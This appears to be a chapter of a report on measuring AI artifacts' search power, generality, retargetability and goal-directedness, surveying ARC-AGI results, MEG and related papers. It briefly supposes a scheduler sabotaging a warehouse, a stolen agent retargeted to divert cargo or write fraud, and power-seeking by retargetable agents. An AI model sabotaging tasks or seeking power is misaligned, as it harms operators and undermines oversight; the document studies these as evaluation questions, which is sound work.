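The slope is the average gain each time the computation doubles. Suppose agent C solves 40% of a set of scheduling problems in one minute each and 64% in eight minutes each. Eight minutes is three doublings, so the slope is 24/3 = 8 percentage points per doubling. Rule list A has a slope of zero because it looks up its answer and stops.

An artifact can produce a steep slope by guessing repeatedly, without searching intelligently, if the evaluator can check its answers. A program with a 10% chance of success on each guess will succeed at least once in eight guesses 57% of the time. To distinguish repeated guessing from better search, the evaluator can compare one eight-minute run of agent C with the best of eight separate one-minute runs. If the single run solves 64% of the problems and the separate runs solve 50%, the extra 14 percentage points come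 from building on earlier work within the run.

A slope of zero does not rule out search either. The Leela network looks ahead, but it does the same amount of computation for every position, so there is no search budget to increase. The complete Leela engine can use more computation, because its tree search can examine more positions. The slope will also flatten if the score is close to 100%, or if the artifact stops before its time runs out, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in PostTrainBench.

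Slopes can change outside the range tested. The Fast scheduler cut overtime by 18 hours between 100 and 1,000 trials but by only one hour between 10,000 and 100,000, so a forecast based on its early progress would have been far too optimistic. Deep kept improving for longer, cutting overtime by 25 hours between 100 and 1,000 trials and by 19 between 1,000 and 10,000, but by only 6 between 10,000 and 100,000.

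The slope still matters for a limit, because computation is often the easiest thing for a user to add. Suppose a rule forbids schedulers that solve more than 70% of the test problems. Agent C scores 64% with eight minutes per problem, so it passes. If its slope stays at 8 points per doubling of time, it reaches 72% with sixteen minutes and breaks the rule with no change to its code.

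## How can an artifact's generality be measured?

An artifact's *generality* is the range of tasks and goals it handles well. Search power doesn't capture this, because it measures performance on one class of problems, and the ranking of two systems can change with the class. A good chess engine, for example, beats an all-round planner at chess but loses to it at nearly everything else. Averaging over all possible problems doesn't help, because every search method has the same average performance under the no-free-lunch theorem. To compare the engine and the planner overall, an evaluator needs a measure of generality and has to decide how much each task counts.

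### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count every task that a computer could set. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
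- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess and a simulated warehouse are both environments.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

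The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there are only two environments, chess and a game from their paper in which the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. Say the shortest program that describes the game is 3 bits long and the shortest that describes chess is 10 bits, though real programs would be much longer.

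| Artifact | Alternating game (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Planner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1002 |

The planner scores over 100 times as high, and perfect chess would raise the engine's score only to 0.0010. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation. The learner can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial ones outside chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

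The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how difficult it is to do well there. This is a problem for judging artifacts because a real warehouse or stock market takes a very long program to describe, so great skill in one adds almost nothing to Υ. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

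### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or *reference machine*. Legg and Hutter treat this as a small problem, because switching languages changes K by no more than the length of a translation program. But K is in the exponent, so a few bits can change the weights a lot. Suppose another language has chess built in, so chess takes 3 bits to describe and the alternating game takes 10. The engine now scores 0.1125 and the planner 0.0258, reversing their order.

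Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be almost total. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They define an environment that gives zero reward forever if an agent's first action matches AIXI's, and full reward forever otherwise. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum.

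These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but it is hard to state what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter discuss a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which failed. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. A regulator could pick one and would have to defend the choice, much as an evaluator has to pick a default distribution before counting bits.

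Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer their formula as a definition rather than a test, and accept that any test would have to use a finite sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) work on turning the formula into a practical test, a task they describe as "not straightforward".

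### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Υ fully counts skills that the builder put into the artifact, so a planner with a thousand stored recipes could outscore one that would learn any of them in an afternoon. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) corrects for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its *priors*), how much experience it had, and how far the test situations differ from that experience (the *generalization difficulty*).

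Suppose two schedulers perform equally well in a new warehouse, but one needed five days of records to reach that performance and the other needed five hundred. The first scores higher under Chollet's definition, unless its builder gave it the warehouse's layout in advance.

Discounting prior knowledge makes more sense when comparing methods of learning than when setting a limit on artifacts, because an artifact with a huge stock of built-in skills can do harm without learning anything. Efficiency is still worth measuring, since it indicates how the artifact might cope with situations that neither the builder nor the evaluator foresaw.

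#### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the definition into practice. In the first two versions, the test-taker must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It scores systems on *action efficiency*, which compares the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need.

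The best AI systems have now almost completely solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Four months earlier, GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The three versions still distinguish weaker systems. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

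ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

Like a benchmark score, Astra's result depended heavily on its harness. Astra scored up to 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one request to the next, and up to 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning.

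Counting moves also leaves out the computation between them, which may be enormous even for an artifact that learns from very few moves. Astra's best runs in the two harnesses cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. On the earlier tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

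A perfect score shows that a system can quickly learn small games with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It compared models' scores on the first two versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, which reflect human preferences, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably have higher ratings. The games also cannot show that a new artifact is more general than existing systems that already score 100% on them.

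### Separating generality from capability

A single score also combines the range of tasks a system can do with how difficult those tasks can be. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) separates the two, using the example of a pocket calculator. People consider a calculator general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general, however many digits it could handle. On this view, a general system handles all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, and that level can be low.

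Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a calculation. The evaluator gives each task a difficulty h and plots ψ(h), the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

generality Γ = 1/S

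Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and no task beyond it, and grows if the system fails easy tasks while solving harder ones.

Suppose a specialist solves every task up to difficulty 8 in half of all subjects, and no others. It solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 8, so Ψ = 4 and M = 16. An all-rounder solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none above it, so Ψ = 3 and M = 4.5.

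| Artifact | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| All-rounder | 3 | 0 | Infinite |

The specialist is more capable and the all-rounder is more general, which describes the chess engine and the planner better than any single ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also provide a normalized scale from −1 to 1, which avoids the infinite score.

There are real cases of this kind. On a test that involves continuing series of letters, two simple programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some hard series but failed on easy ones that followed a different pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and normalized generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

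The method does not require dividing tasks into subjects, as other scales of generality do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale, proposed by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which the fourth level covers most domains of human cognitive work and the fifth covers all of them. A law could easily refer to these levels, but an artifact's level would depend on how somebody divided the work into domains.

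Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead need a measure of difficulty, and their results depend on which one they choose. When they compared 419 programs that classify flowers, the most general was a type of decision tree under one measure and a support vector machine under another. Difficulty for people doesn't always predict difficulty for an AI, so an artifact might appear to have odd gaps in its abilities only because the evaluator ranked the tasks by human standards.

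The formula for spread matters too. Dhar and colleagues also define generality as 1/S, but their S measures how widely the difficulties of the tasks a system solves vary around their average. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 12 has a generality of 0.08, lower than the specialist's 0.22, although it solves everything the specialist solves and much more. This formula would be a poor basis for a limit, because an artifact could appear less general by becoming more capable.

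### Pointing an artifact at a new goal

Generality covers goals as well as tasks, so it includes what Flint calls *retargetability*, the ease of giving a system a new target. A chess engine is retargetable within chess, since reversing its scoring function makes it choose losing moves, but no small change will make it schedule trucks. Retargeting program B takes one changed line of code, while retargeting agent C takes only a new sentence in its instructions.

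Generality often matters more than a high score on one goal when judging an artifact's danger. A thief who steals a superhuman chess engine can only win at chess, but one who steals C, even if C is mediocre at cutting overtime, could tell it to divert cargo or write fraudulent letters to the hauliers, and it would apply the same planning ability to the new task. There are exceptions, such as a program that only designs poisons, which is dangerous without any retargeting. But when an artifact's goal is harmless, the danger often depends mainly on what else somebody could make it do, on purpose or by mistake.

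Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a second reason for concern. They treat a decision-maker as a function that takes a setting, such as a list of utilities, and returns the probability of each outcome. The decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if one fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

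Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that maximizes utility avoids the ghost under most assignments. It doesn't need to value survival for its own sake, because Pac-Man has to stay alive to reach either fruit.

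Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking, because staying alive keeps more options open. They prove that the tendency does not require a perfect maximizer. If n different rearrangements each redirect the decision-maker from A to B without producing duplicate settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. A highly retargetable artifact may therefore protect its own options under most of the goals somebody could give it. However, the result counts rearranged settings equally, and people don't choose goals by shuffling utilities, so it does not give the probability that a particular agent, given a particular instruction, will seek power.

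Their definition is also too broad to serve as a score. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable, because it favours the two fruits over death under every setting, yet nobody can steer it. An evaluator could measure steering more directly:

retargeting gain = score on the new goal when told to pursue it − score on the new goal when told to pursue the old one

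Suppose C's schedules use 500 litres of fuel a day when C is instructed to minimize overtime and 400 when it is instructed to minimize fuel. Its retargeting gain is then 100 litres a day. The random agent uses the same amount either way, so its gain is zero. The evaluator would also record what had to change to produce the gain, since rewriting a sentence takes seconds and retraining a network may take weeks.

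This test covers only the goals somebody chooses to try. A LessWrong essay, *Goal completeness is like Turing completeness for AGI*, describes the extreme case, a *goal-complete* AI that can take any goal as its input and effectively steer the future towards it, much as a computer can run any program. One commenter objected that, averaged over every conceivable goal, a superintelligence would do no better than random actions, and added that random actions would eventually reach any goal. The essay's author replied that very slow or weak steering is a degenerate case, and that humans stand out because they can steer towards a very broad range of goals much better than chance. This reply is reasonable, but it means a claim of goal-completeness has to specify the range of goals and the time allowed.

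### A learning rule tested on unfamiliar games

A learning algorithm receives its goal as a reward signal, so it is designed to be given different goals. How widely it works has to be tested separately, as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) did for an algorithm that a machine had discovered.

People normally write the rule that a reinforcement-learning agent uses to update itself after receiving rewards. Oh and colleagues instead used a neural network as the rule, starting with a random one. They had a large population of agents learn with it, each in its own environment, then calculated how to adjust the network so that the agents would learn better. Repeating this many times produced a working rule, called DiscoRL. In the terms used here, the discovery process is the builder and DiscoRL is the artifact. DiscoRL is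 also a builder, because it trains agents.

They made two versions of the rule:

| Version | Environments used for discovery | Environments held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen's games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. Crafter is a survival game and NetHack is a complicated dungeon game.

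DiscoRL outperformed the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. It worked well in held-out environments whose observations and actions were very different from those used for discovery. It could train agents that had more parameters and used more data than those in the discovery process. The rule improved as Oh and colleagues added more environments, and more varied and complex ones.

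This is strong evidence that the rule the builder produced is not specific to Atari. But it is evidence of the rule's ability to train agents, not of any single agent's ability to play new games. In each held-out environment, DiscoRL trained new agents, which had to learn the game from experience. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether the same model can work out each unfamiliar game without retraining.

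### What held-out tests leave unsampled

Success on a held-out test gives a lower bound on an artifact's generality, because it shows that the artifact can do at least one thing its builder did not train it to do. Estimating how much more general the artifact is requires an assumption about how the evaluator chose the tests.

If an evaluator draws n environments at random from a class and the artifact succeeds in all of them, then with 95% confidence it would succeed in at least 0.05^(1/n) of the class. With three environments this lower bound is only 37%, so the artifact could still fail in most of the class. With a hundred, the bound is 97%.

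Oh and colleagues tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which are well-known research games rather than a random sample. Like the training games, they run on a computer, provide rewards and can be restarted after a failure. Good results on them are weak evidence of performance on tasks without a clear reward or a second chance. Other held-out tests are similarly limited. The Huxley-Gödel agents were tested only on coding, and PostTrainBench grades each trained model on a single benchmark.

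Retargetable artifacts have to be tested across goals as well as environments. Testing agent C in fifty warehouses with four goals takes 200 runs. If the four goals concern overtime, fuel, punctuality and cost, the evaluator will learn a lot about how C runs warehouses but nothing about how well it could defraud a haulier.

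## How can an artifact's goal-directedness be measured?

Retargeting tests show which goals somebody could give an artifact, but not whether it already pursues one or how consistently. *Goal-directedness* is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. It matters for a limit on artifacts because people who know a system's goal can better forecast what it will do in situations they haven't tested, including those where its goal conflicts with theirs.

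### Agents and devices

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described different ways to explain a system. The *physical stance* predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and the way it is built. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain it. For the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the intentional stance is more useful. The network's mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot about its play.

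Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* chooses the best actions for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents considered, and M_device is the same average over devices.

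They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move from its previous move and whatever was in the cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. This less efficient journey gave stronger evidence of a goal because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device was unlikely to get there.

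These odds depend on which explanations the observer considers. A triangle that always turned at walls might seem to avoid them on purpose, but the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts its path without assuming a goal. A triangle heading purposefully for an empty corner would match none of the four goals.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a choice between two categories. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the amount by which a supposed goal predicts a system's choices better than a uniform guess does. For a known utility function U, the calculation has four steps:

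1. List the system's decisions, the options in each, and what the system knows when it decides.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. (A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation.) These maximum-entropy policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does at U.
3. Pick the one that best predicts what the system really does, meaning the one that gives its choices the highest average log-probability.
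4. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform guess would give the same choices.

As a formula, for a policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ (log π′(D) − log(1/n_D)) ], summed over decisions D

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, π′(D) is the probability π′ assigns to the choice made in decision D, and n_D is the number of options in D.

When there is only one decision, each maximum-entropy policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(d)), where β is called the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best option more reliably. Considering every value of β makes it possible to detect a goal even in a system that pursues it badly.

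Suppose a dispatching program sends each truck to one of two docks, and 90% of the time it picks the one that causes less overtime. The maximum-entropy policy that best predicts these choices also picks the better dock 90% of the time. With utilities of 1 and 0, this policy has β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits. A uniform guess gets log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit, so MEG is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits.

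| How often the program picks the better dock | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

A program that always picks the worse dock scores a full bit, the same as one that always picks the better dock, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention the option of multiplying the score by −1 whenever a policy does worse than random. The unsigned score seems more useful for judging artifacts, provided that the evaluator also reports whether the policy does better or worse than random. A scheduler that reliably chooses the worst dock may be sabotaging the warehouse, yet it would score zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power.

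Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence. It adds up over decisions, so a hundred truck assignments like those in the example would give 53 bits. The same program therefore scores higher on a longer test, and scores are comparable only between artifacts that face the same decisions.

#### When nobody knows the goal

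Evaluators often suspect that an artifact is pursuing a goal without knowing what the goal is. For this case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and keep the highest value. The class might contain every utility function over certain *target variables*, such as overtime and fuel. Their algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts both the network and β until the predictions stop improving. This search can miss the utility function with the highest MEG, so the result is a lower bound.

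The evaluator must choose the targets carefully. If the targets include the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little.

One theorem makes the choice easier. If a system can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. Suppose agent C can affect next year's profits only through this week's delivery times and costs. If C is directed towards the profits, it must appear at least as directed towards the delivery times and costs, so an evaluator can find the evidence this week.

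### What the MEG experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it up an extra square. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

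One experiment extended the goal region from one square to four, which makes the task easier, and scored an optimal policy each time. The scores are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward function | MEG, unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task got easier, because more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. MEG can therefore detect that a system is pursuing a goal but misidentify the goal.

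In the other experiment, the best policy was made to act at random for a fraction of the time. With one random action in ten, the score for the true reward was only 2.4 nats, and with five in ten it was 0.2. One likely reason for such low scores is that maximum-entropy policies make a mistake less often the more it reduces the reward, whereas these policies made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. With an unknown utility function, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9.

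Both experiments used a world small enough to calculate every policy exactly. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large systems, and that it requires running different policies in the artifact's environment, not just watching the artifact. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment. A low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, so the system may still be strongly directed towards something nobody measured.

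### A ratio of likelihoods

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal by comparing ways in which a policy could have arisen. They define three:

- *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks a policy at random.
- *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) picks a reward function at random, then a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same but gives almost no reward in most states, so a good policy has to plan further ahead.

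The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is then a ratio such as

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS)

If the two methods are equally likely beforehand, G equals c/(1 − c), where c is the probability that URS produced the policy. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate c. For example, if c is 0.8, the policy is four times as likely to have come from optimizing some reward as from a random draw.

One study generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The feature that best distinguished the two groups was how often a policy chose an action that left it in the same state. Optimized policies did this less often and tended to reach more states. These features are typical of policies that keep their options open, but a system built to keep something unchanged might lack them and still have a goal.

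They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token of the solutions, which is roughly like dense rewards, and others from a single random token per solution, which is roughly like sparse rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could separate the two kinds, even for models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The training method therefore left a detectable trace, but this is weak evidence about goals, since nobody has shown that a model trained on one token per solution pursues goals any more than the other models do.

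### Does behaviour change when its consequences change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

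The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and if it chooses left, 30%. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to choosing left.

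The test can also separate ultimate goals from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies every agent and its goals. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to a change, which few real artifacts do.

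A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. Likewise, a network that has finished training won't adapt if its actions start to have different consequences, but training it under those consequences would have produced a different network.

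This matters a lot for artifacts made by an AI. Rule list A fails on its own but passes if the evaluator counts the builder as part of the system, because the builder would have written different rules for a different warehouse. Agent C might pass without its builder because, although its weights are also frozen, it can read that a dock has closed or that a haulier has changed its prices, and plan accordingly. An evaluator who wants to know what C will do after delivery should leave the builder out, unless the builder will keep updating C.

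MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also cowrote *Discovering Agents*, point out that the causal test gives only a yes or no. It also requires someone to label variables as "mechanisms" that the experimenter can change, and the same situation can contain an agent or not depending on the labels. MEG avoids both problems, but it measures behaviour only in the conditions of the test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest recalculating MEG after changing the consequences, but leave this to future work.

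### Tests on language models

The usual test of a language model's goal-directedness gives it a goal in the prompt. The difficulty is that a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

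GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To estimate how well a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to determine the height of a block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's height. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, then GD = (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because the simulation it is compared with makes errors of the same size.

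They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most models had a GD below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its GD was lower.

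Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The Gemini models generally did better when an experimenter led them through the same steps in one conversation, so longer conversations did not explain most of the shortfall. However, developers may train models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity instead. A low GD shows weak pursuit of the goal in the prompt but doesn't measure pursuit of other goals. These models are also well behind today's, so the scores are a better guide to the method than to current systems.

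#### Persistence and distraction

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether an agent continues until it has finished a specified amount of work. Its benchmark, PushBench, requires a certain number of distinct valid items, and a separate program checks each one. Agents often submitted duplicates or declared the job complete too early. A controller that tracked verified progress succeeded in 69% to 78% of collection tasks. On another kind of task, a controller that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25% to 50% of the time in settings where standard controllers never did. The persistence therefore came partly from the control code, so goal-directedness, like a benchmark score, is a property of a model and its harness together.

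*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigated fully visible mazes. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

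The model pursued the goal less consistently when the key was useless. With no door in the maze, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. A test with only doors and useful keys would not have revealed that the model also goes after useless ones.

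They also examined whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal representation of the maze. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, then judged each move against this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches must be coincidences, though, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. Editing single layers where the probe read the map did not change the model's moves, so it remains unclear whether the model uses this information.

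### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure an artifact's goal-directedness, mainly because behaviour never settles which goal a system has. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each supposed goal predicts the same run, and an observer can always add another condition to the goal. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits somebody's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

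They add that the models become unworkable when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. The same difficulty would arise with Agent C if it dealt with hauliers who bargain back. An evaluator could simulate hauliers with fixed habits, but the score would then leave out much of C's bargaining.

Rajcic and Søgaard's technical objection to MEG is less convincing. They say that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so every mouse would count as fully directed towards cheese. MEG gives the wandering mouse zero bits, and they reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid. But MEG measures evidence of a goal, so a score of zero means there is no evidence that the mouse is directed towards cheese.

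They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system. Different networks can pursue the same goal by different means, and part of a goal may lie outside the network, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

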